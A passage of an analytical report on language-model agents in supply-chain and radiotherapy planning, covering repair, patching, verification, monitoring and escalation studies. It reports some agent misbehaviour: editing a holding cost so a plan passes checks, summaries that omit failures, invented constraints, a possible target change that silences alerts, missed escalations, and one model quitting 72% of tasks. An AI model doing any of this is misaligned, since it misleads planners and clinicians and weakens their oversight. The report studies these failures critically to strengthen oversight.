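In the same transcript, the retailer can order at most 20 units per period while demand averages 45. The agent decides that the limit must be wrong and loosens it. This is correct, because the researchers planted that error. In a real company, the limit might be 20 because a supplier had lost a production line, and the agent would make the same edit.

The validator then flags that the retailer has 45 units in stock at a holding cost of 8 each, while the warehouse has only 12 at a holding cost of 3 each. The agent changes the retailer's holding cost in the model to 3. The total cost falls from 12,487 to 11,832 and the plan passes every check. The planted error was the order limit, so the holding cost of 8 was presumably correct and the saving exists only in the model. The fourth check, as the paper defines it, should have rejected a cost that no longer matched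 the specification, and the transcript doesn't show why it passed. A planner who saw that the retailer's holding cost had been changed from 8 to 3 would probably have questioned it.

The checks were also less strict than they appear. Ao and colleagues switched off any check that a correct repair might fail because of how they had planted the error, so the bullwhip check applied to none of the ten errors, and four of the errors had only one check. None of the five checks compares the repaired model's capacity with what a plant can really make, so a repair that deleted A's cap could pass them all. The true share of unsound repairs may well be higher than one in four.

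Ao and colleagues recommend that companies write down what counts as a sensible plan in their own business and turn those criteria into checks. This is good advice for rules that always hold, such as a plant's physical capacity. But the checks can't be used to choose between disappointing customers and paying for overtime this week unless someone has made that decision in advance.

### Patching a model that is already in use

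*Democratizing Large-Scale Re-Optimization with LLM-Guided Model Patches* (Ye, Deza and colleagues, 2026) describes ReOpt-LLM, a system that lets users report changes in ordinary language to an optimisation model that experts have built and validated. The language model drafts patches from a list of 13 operations instead of rewriting the code. Each patch gives the part of the model to change and the new value. If a customer orders ten more units, the patch records +10 and an ordinary program does the addition. The language model then picks solving techniques from a toolbox, the solver runs, and a validator tests whether the new plan meets the request. If the first attempt and one retry both fail, the system keeps the old model and the old plan, which is a sensible default.

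The researchers tested the system on 30 requests about production and ship-loading at a phosphate site in Morocco run by OCP, and on 30 about final exams at Cornell University. GPT-5 met all 30 exam requests with patches, but only 10 when it edited the code directly. At OCP, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini met 29 of 30 with patches. None of the three models tested made the right change there by editing the code directly, although most of their edits still led to a feasible plan. Each test had six kinds of request, and for the exams the researchers had told the language model which form of patch each kind needed. The system would probably do less well on unfamiliar requests.

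The new plan often has to stay close to the old one because ships are already on their way and crews have their rosters. At OCP, the toolbox starts the solver from a saved earlier plan (a warm start) and gives it tuned settings and shortcuts for that site. This mainly saves time. Choosing from the toolbox halved the average solving time to 97 seconds and raised the average share of shipments fulfilled from 87% to 96%.

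But a warm start doesn't guarantee a similar plan. Suppose the two-plant company makes 60 units at A and 40 at B, and B's cost falls from 8 to 4.90 per unit, just below A's 5. The solver can start from the old plan, but it will finish with 30 at A and 70 at B, moving 30 units between plants to save 3. A charge of 1 for each unit moved would prevent this. Ye and colleagues describe closeness as a goal for OCP, but their main measures there are shipments fulfilled, solving time and the optimality gap, so the results don't show how much of each plan changed. The exam timetable doesn't need to stay close to an earlier version, since the registrar can revise it freely before publication. The old timetable is only a useful starting point, and the solver has an hour instead of five minutes.

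### Writing the whole model

Agents that write the entire optimisation model have more opportunities to leave out or distort a constraint. In OR-License, the test on paid consulting projects, Wang and colleagues combined validity and quality in one score, where 1 matches the human experts and an invalid plan counts as zero. The best language model scored 0.87, and invalid plans accounted for about 86% of the shortfall. The same model could pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a successful trial doesn't show that the next plan will be valid.

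In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three language models write reusable programs for 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems, and ran them on 4,577 sets of data. When the programs passed the problem to an established solver through the Python package OR-Tools, they answered 44% to 72% of cases correctly, depending on the language model, and 11% to 16% of the answers they returned were wrong. When the language models wrote the search method themselves in plain Python, 14% to 39% of the returned answers were wrong.

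Asking for faster programs produced median speed gains of only 3% to 12% and sometimes led to more wrong answers. With OR-Tools, the share of wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest of the three, doubled from 16% to 32%, while the other two hardly changed. One cause was that the language models added limits they had not verified. In the two-plant example, an agent might notice that A always makes at least 50 units and add that as a rule to narrow the search. The rule is harmless until the fire, when it conflicts with A's new cap of 10. Deleting it is then the right repair, but someone has to know that the agent invented it. The researchers recommend using the language model to state the decisions, constraints and objective, and checking any search shortcuts separately.

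### When the checker makes the same mistake

Several research groups have tried to automate the checking of a new model. In *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes up to ten candidate programs from the same request. For each constraint, the solver tries to build three small test plans, one within the limit, one exactly at it and one beyond it. The language model is given each plan and the original request, but not the program, and judges whether the plan is allowed. In a second test, one number is hidden from the program's best plan, and the language model has to work it out from the rest. The method selects the program whose results agree most often with the language model's answers.

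This can catch a slip in the code, because a specific plan is much easier to judge than a page of constraints. It's less helpful when the request is unclear. Suppose a planner types "Plant A down 40 this week", meaning that A has lost 40 of its 60 units and can make 20. The language model reads this as "down to 40" and writes *a* ≤ 40. The solver builds test plans with A below 40, at 40 and above 40. If the language model still reads the request the same way, it accepts the first two and rejects the third, as the program does. The program passes every test even though its limit is twice what A can make. A misreading that passes this check can lead to a shortage several handoffs later.

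*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different check with a similar weakness. One agent translates the finished model back into a description of its structure, and another compares this with the structure that an earlier agent drew from the request. Two more agents put the solution into words and look for anything illogical. The system reached an average accuracy of 64% on five benchmarks, compared with 33% for a plain prompt, but only 45% on a set of industrial problems. If the earlier agent had written "A can make 40", the translation would match it. The sentence "A makes 40 units and B makes 60" would also seem logical to anyone who didn't know that A could make only 20. So it would make sense to show that sentence to the planner as well as to another agent.

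### Approving a list of changes

A confirmation step before solving could list the changes in ordinary language, such as "Plant A's limit this week: 60 → 40". The planner who meant 20 would probably notice without reading any constraints. An ordinary program should write the list by comparing the old and new optimisation models. If the language model writes the list, it may repeat its own misunderstanding or leave out a change. Patches make the comparison easier because each one already records what it changes. Ye and colleagues say that users can review the patches before the solver runs, but their published procedure goes straight from drafting to solving, and their tests used prepared requests without human reviewers.

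The list also needs to include how long each change lasts. In one of their small examples, a user reports that a plant will be under maintenance for two days, and the patch sets its supply to zero. The example model has only one period, so the patch has no end date, and the printed summary omits the two days. ReOpt-LLM keeps the changed model for the next request. In live use, a patch like this would leave the plant's supply at zero until someone remembered to restore it.

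When the change is a repair, the list should also include its consequence, such as "20 units of customer orders will not ship" beside "Demand: 100 → 80", so that the approver knows what they are agreeing to. The approver should also have authority over whatever is changing. A planner can correct a typing error, but the plant manager should confirm a higher limit for B, and someone in sales should agree to any cut in orders.

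A correct list doesn't guarantee a good plan. In the one OCP case that failed with GPT-4.1 mini, the patch was exactly right, but the solver ran out of time and returned a plan that fulfilled 7 of 58 shipments. A reviewer would have been right to approve the patch but would still have needed to see the plan.

### Choosing between readings

Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Social Impact*, propose that the user choose from a few candidate solutions based on different interpretations of the request. They have in mind tasks such as planning health posts and security patrols, where officials know a great deal that the model leaves out. They support this step with reasoning and report no test of it with users.

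For "Plant A down 40", the planner would see two results. If A can make 40, the plan is 40 from A and 60 from B, at a cost of 680. If A can make 20, the company can make only 90 units, which is 10 short. Even a planner who would have skimmed past a single restated request would notice the difference.

The agent shouldn't choose between the two readings by cost. ReOpt-LLM can also draft several versions of a change, and among those whose plans meet the request it keeps the one with the lowest objective value. Loosening a constraint can never raise the minimum cost, so when two readings differ only in strictness, the stricter one can never have the lower cost. Here ReOpt-LLM would keep the reading in which A makes 40, because the other has no feasible plan. A planner under pressure might also be tempted to pick the looser reading, so it would be safer for the agent to ask whether A can make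 40 or 20 before showing the resulting plan.

The method only works if the right reading is among the candidates. Ten programs from the same language model may all contain the same mistake, and the planner would then see one plan and no sign of doubt. Two different readings can also produce the same plan at first. If the agent can't tell whether A's lower limit applies for this week or until further notice, both readings give the same plan this week, and only a list of changes with end dates would show the planner that there was a choice to make.

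## Planning, monitoring and correcting in a loop: JD.com's planning agent

OptiRepair stops once a plan passes its checks, but a company keeps planning. Sales come in above or below the plan, someone adjusts it, and the next plan starts from the adjusted one. In September 2025 the Chinese online retailer JD.com described an agent that takes part in this whole cycle. It collects data, analyses it, writes a plan, compares the plan with actual sales and recommends corrections.

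### How the agent builds a plan

JD.com's example is a request for the computer department's November sales plan. The agent handles it in five steps.

1. It retrieves the department's standard operating procedure, which is guidance drawn from earlier planning rounds. The procedure tells it to study past sales, traffic and user growth, identify the key factors and then write the plan.
2. It classifies the intent of the request, which here is to generate a plan.
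3. A planning agent turns the procedure into three tasks: analyse the department, analyse the wider market, and write the plan.
4. An execution agent carries out the first task. It writes a database query and then Python code to analyse the result. It builds the code from four basic operations with defined inputs and outputs, so a person can check one operation at a time.
5. The result returns to the planning agent as an "observation". The planning agent removes the finished task, and it may reorder the other tasks or add new ones. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until no tasks are left.

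Once the plan is in effect, a correction agent compares actual daily sales with the planned figures. If they diverge, it looks for causes, such as low traffic or a weak promotion, and advises the business staff on what to change.

Two of these steps could go wrong without anyone noticing. "Redo the November plan" might mean correcting the current plan or starting again, and an agent that misclassifies the request could discard changes the planner wanted to keep. The task list can also change after every step, so a planner who accepted the three tasks at the start hasn't accepted a fourth that the agent adds later. JD.com doesn't describe a confirmation step at either point.

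### Where the November target comes from

The agent recommends a sales target of about RMB 120 million. It describes this as 15% growth over "the previous period" and says that a 150% increase in the holiday promotion budget can achieve it. Growth of 15% implies sales of about RMB 104 million in the previous period, but the example doesn't include that figure. It's unclear whether the previous period is October or November of the year before. November includes Singles' Day, a major online shopping event, so a comparison with October would count the usual holiday peak as growth.

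The 15% figure is also hard to trace. The printed query returns monthly totals for sales, page views and users over the past 730 days. The table compares the agent's analysis with what those totals could show.

| Statement in the analysis | Could the query support it? |
|---|---|
| November sales have grown steadily over the past years | Barely: 730 days contain two Novembers, which allow one comparison |
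| Page views have fallen slightly | Yes |
| Fewer new users are arriving, but existing users are staying | No: the query doesn't separate new users from existing ones |
| Promotions, product updates, competitors and marketing drive sales | No: the query returns no data on any of these |

The unsupported statements may still be true. The operating procedure mentions promotions as an example of a key factor, so the language model may have taken the idea from there. The market analysis might have supplied more evidence, but the example doesn't include the results, and JD.com probably simplified the example for publication. Even so, a reviewer who had only these steps could not reconstruct the target.

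The planning agent then receives all four statements as one observation, which doesn't distinguish the finding about page views from the guess about promotions. By the final task, the observation contains a whole sales plan, introduced as "based on detailed data analysis", that already includes the 150% budget increase and the 15% rise in sales. The last step repeats the 15% figure and adds the target. None of the printed steps calculates how much a promotion raises sales.

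The example also doesn't use a solver, so nobody can say that this plan is better than another. Suppose the promotion budget was RMB 4 million. A 150% increase would add RMB 6 million to gain just under RMB 16 million in sales. At a 10% profit margin, the company would lose money.

The best place for a check is between the analysis and the writing of the plan. The agent could attach a query result or calculation to each statement it can support and label the rest as assumptions. An ordinary program could recalculate the numbers, leaving the planner a much shorter list to judge. That list would include the claim that 150% more budget gives 15% more sales, which the planner may well be able to judge by remembering what happened the last time the department increased its budget.

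### What JD.com measured

JD.com tried the system on replenishment, the work of deciding how much stock to order and when. It reports that weekly data processing and analysis took about 40% less time. The share of plans within 5% of the actual figures rose by 22%, and the stock fulfilment rate rose by 2 to 3%.

These results are hard to interpret. If half the plans had been within 5% before, a rise of 22% could bring the share to 61% if JD.com means a relative increase, or 72% if it means percentage points. JD.com doesn't give the starting share, the number of plans or the length of the trial, which had no control group. It also doesn't count the agent's errors or say who approves a plan or a correction. The time saving is the most believable of the three results, because language models can write queries and summarise the output quickly.

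The accuracy figure is also unclear because the trial included the correction agent, and JD.com doesn't say whether it counted the original plans or the corrected ones. Suppose the original plan was 120, the agent corrected it to 108 on the 20th of the month, and actual sales were 106. The original plan is off by 13% and the corrected plan by about 2%. If JD.com counted the corrected plans, an agent that made frequent corrections could score well even if its first plans were poor. By the time of the correction, buyers may already have ordered stock for 120.

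JD.com has tested other planning software more rigorously. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with a small neural network, not a language model, that decides how much stock to order. The experiment ran for a month in September 2025 and covered 331 snack products, in 3,899 combinations of product and warehouse. It compared products managed by the network with others that stayed on JD.com's existing algorithm. A difference-in-differences analysis then subtracted the change in the control group from the change in the treated group, to remove any improvement that both groups shared. The network raised the in-stock rate by 2.29% and cut holding costs by about 30%. The planning agent's gain in stock fulfilment is of a similar size, but it was measured without a control group, so some or all of it could have had other causes.

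### A summary that assumes success

The system in *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization*, the supply chain case study from August 2025, leaves more of the decision to planners. The case study concerns a US retailer whose goods take 14 to 20 weeks to arrive from overseas. When one distribution centre runs low, a solver works out which others should send it stock, and the planner reviews the recommended transfers. A language-model agent can change the optimisation model's settings, including service levels and demand forecasts. The system stores its results in a database so planners can trace decisions later.

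In the test, the researcher imposed a shortage on one of five centres. In a simulation without transfers, the centre's stock fell to −1,141 units by week 38 (a negative figure means unmet demand). The solver moved 294 units to the centre. According to the language model's summary, the centre's stock had turned positive and the transfers had saved $394,734.

If both figures cover the same products, 294 extra units would leave the centre 847 short. The simulated figure could instead combine several products, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. The saving of more than $1,300 per unit moved also needs careful interpretation, because it consists mainly of avoided shortage penalties, and whoever set up the model chose the size of those penalties.

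The instructions to the language model make a failure hard to report. The model must describe how the transfers resolved the shortages, and it may cover only weeks in which stock moved and savings where the cost fell. If the centre had run out in a week with no transfers, the summary would have left that week out. A planner reviewing this output needs at least one figure calculated by an ordinary program, such as each centre's lowest stock level after the transfers.

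### Review by exception

The monitoring design in Supply Chain Management Review came later and shares an author with that study. Planners approve every response, but the agents alert them only when a target is at risk. This arrangement, known as review by exception, lets the agents decide which problems reach the planners.

The article illustrates this with a consumer goods manufacturer with a 95% service target. Five days into the month, orders in its East region were more than 5% above plan, and the agents expected them to reach 30% above. A competitor had also run out of stock. The agents raised the three-week forecast from 7,000 units to presumably 8,000 (the article has a misprint) and projected a stockout within 14 days. They recommended moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse. The planners received one alert, with the expected costs and the consequences of doing nothing.

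This is a sensible use of a planner's time, and a monthly review might well have found the problem too late. But the example shows only a correct alert. The article doesn't give the number of false alerts or of shortages that triggered no alert. Missed shortages matter more here because the planner receives no recommendation to reject. A company could estimate how many shortages the agents miss by having planners review a random sample of cases the agents judged to be fine.

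The design also lets monitoring signals update the model's parameters and targets automatically. If an agent can lower a service target, it can also prevent the alert that the old target would have triggered. A planner should therefore have to approve changes to targets and alert limits, even when the plan looks healthy.

### What companies say about limits

Public accounts of later systems rarely give an approval limit, such as an order value above which a person must sign. *Flowr* (2026) describes an agent system for supermarket chains in which a person approves every replenishment plan before warehouses and hauliers receive their instructions. This is a clear point for a check, but each plan covers stock for many shops as well as delivery sequences and truck schedules, so a small cut to one shop's stock would be easy to miss.

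Companies that use these tools describe their limits by type of task. Josh Medow, chief executive of the medical shipping company Mercury, told TechTarget that his firm had restricted what its AI tools may do. Its chatbot answers questions from logistics coordinators. The first version failed because it drew on outdated files that contradicted newer ones, so Mercury rebuilt it from verified current documents. Medow doesn't plan to let AI act alone on problems such as a delayed flight, where someone may have to find another carrier, consult the customer and inform the customs broker. A vice president at SAP, which sells planning software, told the same outlet that people want to approve decisions that affect several companies or promises to customers, while many lower-impact decisions can run without human involvement, though he gave no threshold for lower impact.

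JD.com's more recent platform, NetSim, lets managers compare alternatives before they approve a plan. He, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SPORD*, explain that executives rarely accept a plan they can't check and want to see what happens if, say, one warehouse is swapped for another. NetSim simulates possible routes for goods under the company's operating rules, and a solver then chooses among them. He and colleagues argue that such simulation is also needed to check language-model agents, which often propose plans that sound plausible but can't work. For the November sales plan, a simulation could show whether the warehouses could handle RMB 120 million of orders, but not whether a larger promotion budget would bring those orders in.

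### How a baseline drifts

After an agent corrects a plan, its next correction starts from a plan it helped to make. Suppose customers want 100 units of a product every week, and the agent trims the plan by 4% to save on stock. The company sells all 96 units, but customers who find an empty shelf usually leave no record. The agent therefore takes 96 as the new level of demand and trims 4% again. Neither cut triggers the planner's alert, which is set for weekly changes above 5%.

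| Week | Planned units | Change from the week before | Change from the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | −4% | −4% |
| 2 | 92 | −4% | −8% |
| 6 | 78 | −4% | −22% |
| 12 | 61 | −4% | −39% |

The alert never goes off. Sales match the plan every week, but by week 12 the company fails to supply 39 of the 100 units that customers want. By JD.com's accuracy measure, all twelve plans would be within 5% of the actual figure. A planner could still notice that the shelves emptied before the end of each week, which is a good reason to track stock availability alongside accuracy.

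A real agent wouldn't make exactly the same cut every week, but its data would still have gaps. He and colleagues point out that supply chain records contain results only for the choices a company made. If a product has always gone through one warehouse, the data can't show how it would have done in another. When an agent makes the choices, its past decisions determine what data it can learn from later.

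The agent's memory can also carry a mistake forward. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a language model decides how much to order in each period and can write "carry-over insights", short notes that are added to its input for the next period. Such a note could keep plant B's mistaken limit of 45 units in use long after the broken-down lorry was back in service. A planner can read and delete these notes fairly quickly. Giving them end dates, which temporary model changes also need, would limit the damage from any the planner misses.

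Some of the changes a planner sees may have no outside cause. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports an experiment in which the agents' orders varied between runs even though demand was the same, and the variation grew along the supply chain. Averaging repeated answers from the agents did not produce a stable ordering policy, so the researchers also studied training the agents for the task and restricting the orders they could place. A limit on each order would not stop the drift in the table, because every weekly cut is small. The company would also need a limit on the total change since a person last approved the plan.

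A 5% alert measured against the original 100 units would go off in week 2. But if demand really had fallen to 61, the alert would go off every week and planners would soon ignore it. A named person therefore has to be able to reset the baseline. This should be a separate decision, made after seeing the total change since the last reset and the evidence that demand has moved. The monthly planning meeting would be a natural time for it.

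If the agent's own plans have limited sales, past sales can't show whether demand has changed. The company can test this by keeping a few shops on the original plan for as long as the loop runs, as a control group whose orders the agent doesn't set. If those shops still sell 100 units while the others sell 61, the agent's cuts probably caused the difference. The company pays for some extra stock in the control shops.

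## Knowing when to stop: the radiotherapy agent SAGE and the OpenGray benchmark

JD.com's agent stops when its task list is empty, whether or not the plan is good. Radiotherapy planning has more definite goals, such as a minimum dose for a tumour and a maximum for the spinal cord, so an agent can keep trying until its plan meets all of them. Sometimes no plan can meet them all, and the agent then has to recognise this and escalate the case to a person. Two researchers at Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Detroit, tested how often agents do this. They used a set of planning tasks called OpenGray and the records of SAGE, an agent that their group had built.

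### Radiotherapy planning as optimisation

A radiotherapy machine aims beams at a tumour from several directions, and each beam also passes through healthy tissue. A radiation oncologist outlines the target and the nearby organs on a scan, prescribes a dose and sets limits for the organs. The planner, usually a dosimetrist or a medical physicist, then uses an optimiser to look for a plan that meets the prescription and limits. Maniscalco, Park and colleagues (2026) say in *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* that one run of the optimiser takes 5 to 30 minutes. Discussions between the planner and the oncologist usually extend the work to three to seven days.

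The optimisation model divides the beams into narrow beamlets and the body into small blocks called voxels. The optimiser sets the strengths of the beamlets, which determine the dose in every voxel, measured in gray (Gy). One goal might be for 99% of the target to receive at least 66.5 Gy, and another for the spinal cord to stay below 45 Gy. The most common approach, according to *Personalized treatment planning with a model of radiation therapy outcomes*, is to combine the goals in a single objective rather than impose them as constraints. Each goal becomes a penalty with a priority, and the optimiser minimises the total.

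Suppose one voxel belongs both to a target that needs 53.2 Gy and to a jawbone that may receive at most 47.7 Gy. If the optimiser penalises the square of each miss and gives both goals equal priority, the best dose is halfway between them, at 50.45 Gy, and misses both. Tripling the target's priority raises the dose to about 51.8 Gy. No choice of priorities meets both goals, yet the optimiser returns a plan every time. With hard constraints, as in *Mixed integer programming with dose‐volume constraints in intensity‐modulated proton therapy*, limits that are too strict make the model infeasible, and the solver can report it. With penalties, the planner has to judge from a series of plans that narrowly miss their goals whether different priorities would help.

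### How SAGE runs the loop

SAGE adjusts priorities automatically. *Local large language model‐guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning* (Nusrat, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that runs on the hospital's own computers. After each dose calculation, an ordinary program marks every goal as passed or failed. The language model receives these results, the current priorities and up to three previous attempts, and returns new priorities. A second program rejects any priority outside 1 to 200 and any change to an objective that doesn't exist. The optimiser then runs again. The language model can't move a beam or change a dose goal, so a bad reply can do only limited damage.

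A second version plans radiosurgery, which treats a small tumour in the brain with one very high dose. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the scans of 41 past patients. A run ended when a plan met every goal. If none did within ten attempts, the best plan went forward. A medical physicist then accepted the plan or sent it back with a standard request to fit the dose more closely to the target. The better of the two language models tested produced plans comparable to the original clinical plans on the main measures.

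The physicist sees only the finished plan, and a fixed rule determines how long the agent keeps trying. This works well if ten attempts are enough, but less well if the goals are impossible.

### Four systems and their decisions

When a plan misses a goal, you can't tell from the plan alone whether the goal was impossible or the agent chose poor priorities. Nusrat and Thind (2026), in *OpenGray*, therefore built tasks for which they knew the right decision in advance. They started from 100 public head-and-neck cases and kept 30 patients for the evaluation. They tested four systems that differ in how much the language model decides. Each system could run the optimiser three times per task before it submitted a plan or escalated.

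1. A script sets the objectives and adjusts their priorities by fixed rules, without a language model.
2. A validator first runs arithmetic checks for missing organs and contradictory goals, and the script plans whatever passes.
3. A language model reviews the request once and either escalates it or hands it to the script.
4. A full agent, in which the language model chooses every step, plans the case itself.

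The table gives the percentage of right decisions when the language model was GPT-5.6 Terra, a large commercial model from OpenAI.

| Task | Right decision | Script | Checks, then script | One review, then script | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal names an organ that the case doesn't include | Escalate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two stated doses contradict each other | Escalate | 0 | 100 | 100 | 96.6 |
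| Two goals conflict in tissue they share | Escalate | 0 | 90 | 50 | 25 |
| The goals are difficult but possible | Submit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average over patients | | 60.0 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 92.1 |

The averages make both language-model systems look almost as good as the checks because the third row makes up only about 9% of the score. The researchers could construct a shared-tissue conflict for only 10 of the 30 patients. The script scores 60% although it never recognises a contradiction. It escalates a missing organ only because the planning software rejects an objective for that organ, and it gives the reason as "other". If OpenGray required the right reason, the script would score 25.8%.

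In the second row, the request asks for at least 78 Gy in nearly all of the target and at most 77 Gy anywhere in the body. Anyone can see the conflict by comparing two numbers. The third row takes arithmetic on the patient's anatomy. The single review escalated 10 of 20 attempts at those tasks and the full agent 5 of 20, while the checks caught 9 of 10. (The checks always give the same result, so they ran once per task.)

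In an earlier trial, while the researchers were developing the benchmark, a review with the same kind of patient summary escalated all 25 attempts on five other patients. That result was misleadingly good, and a hospital that had tested the review on those five patients would have put it into use with some confidence.

The single review's lead over the full agent is less certain. It averages 3.3 percentage points, and part of that comes from one request that timed out. The difference was not statistically significant in a second test that the researchers added later (p = 0.105).

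The checks also miss problems that appear only in physicians' notes, a weakness the averages don't show. In another set of tasks, a physician's note contradicted one of the formal goals. Neither system without a language model reads such notes, so neither flagged any of the contradictions. The single review flagged the note or escalated in all 60 attempts, and the full agent flagged it in 59. A validator followed by a language-model review would probably catch more than either alone, though Nusrat and Thind didn't test that combination.

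### Proving that a request is impossible

The shared-tissue conflicts involve the mandible (lower jaw), which partly overlaps the target in these patients. The proof that a request can't work relies on counting voxels. Let *O* be the number of voxels that belong to both structures. The target's goal allows at most *m* voxels to receive less than the required dose, and the mandible's goal allows at most *n* voxels to exceed its dose limit. The target's required dose is higher than the mandible's limit.

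Suppose a plan meets both goals. At most *m* of the *O* shared voxels fall short of the target dose, so at least *O* − *m* reach it. Each of those exceeds the mandible's limit, and at most *n* mandible voxels may do so, so *O* − *m* can't be larger than *n*. Therefore, no plan can meet both goals if *O* > *m* + *n*.

For one patient, the target needed 53.2 Gy and the researchers had lowered the mandible's limit to 47.7 Gy. The two structures shared 631 voxels. The target's goal allowed about 1% of its voxels, or 286, to fall short, and the mandible's goal allowed 3 voxels to exceed the limit. No plan could meet both goals, because at least 631 − 286 = 345 shared voxels would have to reach the target dose, 342 more than the mandible's goal allowed.

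The case summary gave the language models the numbers they needed for this: the size of each structure in voxels and the share of it that overlapped each target. But their decisions didn't follow the size of the conflict. The full agent missed a conflict of 198 voxels in both runs, but in one run it escalated a conflict of only 2 voxels. The checks missed only the 2-voxel case, because they worked from rounded figures and ignored any excess of 2 voxels or less.

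The instructions probably contributed to the misses. They told both systems to escalate an infeasible request once they had demonstrated that hard goals were incompatible, and otherwise to plan as well as possible and report any unmet goals. When the single review passed an impossible case to the script, its explanation was that nobody had demonstrated an incompatibility. An agent that doesn't do the arithmetic can always give that reason. An instruction to do the count first and report the result would make that reason harder to give.

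The test can show that a request is impossible but not that it is feasible, because a request whose shared voxels fit within the two allowances may still be impossible for another reason. OpenGray also has no requests that fall just inside the boundary in the same tissue, since nearly all of its feasible tasks tighten the spinal-cord limit instead. An agent that escalated every case with a strict mandible limit might therefore score very well on the benchmark but interrupt physicists far too often in a clinic. The researchers wrote the checks for the same two kinds of contradiction that they planted, so the 99.2% is what a validator can achieve when someone has anticipated the problem.

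### One report for two problems

For each feasible task, the researchers had already found and stored a plan that met every hard goal, using the same optimiser and the same budget. All four systems submitted a plan for every one of these tasks, which OpenGray counts as the right decision. But 24% of the submitted plans missed a goal that the stored plan had met. In the worst case, the goal was for 99% of the main target to receive at least 66.5 Gy. The full agent's plan delivered 56.75 Gy, while the stored plan delivered about 69.4 Gy.

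The researchers reran the script with up to ten times as many iterations per optimisation, and the same six of 25 plans missed the same goals. The extra computing time didn't help because the script had given the optimiser poor objectives, which the optimiser solved accurately.

Each of these submissions listed its unmet goals. So did the 15 plans that the full agent submitted for requests with a shared-tissue conflict, each after using all three optimisations. A physicist who received either kind of report would learn that the plan had missed a goal, but not why. If the request is impossible, the doctor has to relax a goal. But if the agent planned badly, someone should plan the case again, because relaxing the goal would needlessly give the patient a worse treatment.

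A doctor may still accept a plan that misses a goal. In the prostate study, the original clinical plans gave 60 Gy to an average of 6.7% of the bladder, against a limit of 1%. That is reasonable when the patient's anatomy allows nothing better, so the doctor needs to know whether a better plan is possible. The proof can settle this for some requests, and an estimate may help with others. Maniscalco and colleagues' platform includes a model that predicts, from past plans, what dose a patient's anatomy is likely to allow. They use the prediction to choose starting objectives, but a planner could also use it to spot a plan that falls well short of what seems possible.

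A goal attainable in OpenGray may also be harder to reach on a real machine, because the benchmark doesn't limit how complex the beam pattern can be. None of the 540 submitted plans met the complexity limit used for the dataset's reference plans. The full agent's patterns were about 2.8 times as complex as the script's.

### Four runs that reached the limit

Nusrat and Thind then read the logs of 39 SAGE runs from July to September 2026. The runs covered 31 radiosurgery patients, each prescribed 21 Gy in a single treatment, with the same five goals. The plan met all five goals in 35 runs, 28 of which needed only one dose calculation. In the other four runs, one goal failed at every dose calculation, and the run ended at the tenth attempt.

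| Run | Goal that failed throughout | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 27, first | Healthy brain receiving 12 Gy or more | Under 10 cm³ | 11.56 to 12.27 cm³ |
| Patient 27, second | Share of the target receiving 21 Gy | Over 95% | 74.70 to 82.35% |
| Patient 30, first | Highest dose in the target | Under 26.5 Gy | 27.49 to 28.24 Gy |
| Patient 30, second | Highest dose in the target | Under 26.5 Gy | 26.90 to 28.11 Gy |

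For Patient 27, the failure moved from the healthy brain to the target, much as it would in the shared voxel described earlier. Sparing the healthy brain and treating the target may well conflict here, but clinical cases have no known answer, so the logs can't show whether any of the four runs could have succeeded.

In all 88 of its replies, the goals the language model listed as failing were exactly the ones that had failed. But its instructions gave it no way to stop or ask for review, so it could only propose another set of priorities. No log records a person stepping in during a run.

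### The flag that needed a fourth attempt

The instructions did define two flags, phrases for the language model to write in its reply. For Patient 30's second run, they told the model to write one of these, "not feasible with priorities", if the highest dose in the target still failed after four attempts. That dose failed at all ten attempts, but the model never wrote the flag.

The language model could not tell when the fourth attempt had passed, because each prompt included only the three most recent attempts and did not give the attempt number. However many attempts it made, it would have counted at most three. In attempt 7, it discussed the rule in its reasoning, counted the three attempts in the prompt and postponed the flag.

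It would be better for a program to apply the rule, because a program can count attempts without this trouble. The program would also need to end the run. Even if the language model had written the flag, the run would presumably have continued, because only a complete pass or the tenth attempt could end it.

The other flag, "no control", marked a failing goal that no objective controlled. It appeared once, in the tenth attempt of Patient 27's first run, because the software had mishandled a reply from the language model. In attempt 9, the model shortened its list of seven objectives with an ellipsis. The software couldn't read the list and asked the model again, but only the first objective reached the planning system. That objective was an upper limit on the dose to the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the eyes cross. The best way to satisfy an upper limit alone is to give no radiation.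 The optimiser reported that no minimum dose was defined. The system calculated no dose in attempts 9 and 10, and both times it reported the results of attempt 8 again.

Someone who looked only at the final results would have counted ten real attempts when there were eight. The flag was correct, since the one remaining objective couldn't control the dose to the healthy brain, but nobody acted on it. A validator that compared the number of objectives before and after each transfer would have found the fault at once. In the prostate version, objectives missing from a reply keep their current priorities, which gives another protection.

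### An action, a rule and the information it needs

Nusrat and Thind conclude that an agent needs an explicit action to stop and request review, a rule for when to take it, and the information that rule depends on. Their results include failures involving each of these. SAGE had no such action. In Patient 30's second run, the agent had a rule but not the attempt number. The full agent in OpenGray had the action and the numbers, but its rule let it continue unless it had produced a proof.

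Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested the first two requirements separately. They gave 12 language models 144 risky tasks with simulated tools, such as bank transfers and door locks, where the user's instructions left out something important. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding a rule that they must quit if they lacked information or couldn't rule out harm raised it by 0.40. Another language model did the scoring, and most of the models tested are now old, but the difference suggests that the option to quit doesn't achieve much on its own.

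The rule can also cause many interruptions. Claude 4 Sonnet, which gained the most, quit 72% of the tasks. That rate may be right for deliberately risky tasks, but a planner would soon stop using an agent that handed back 72% of ordinary requests.

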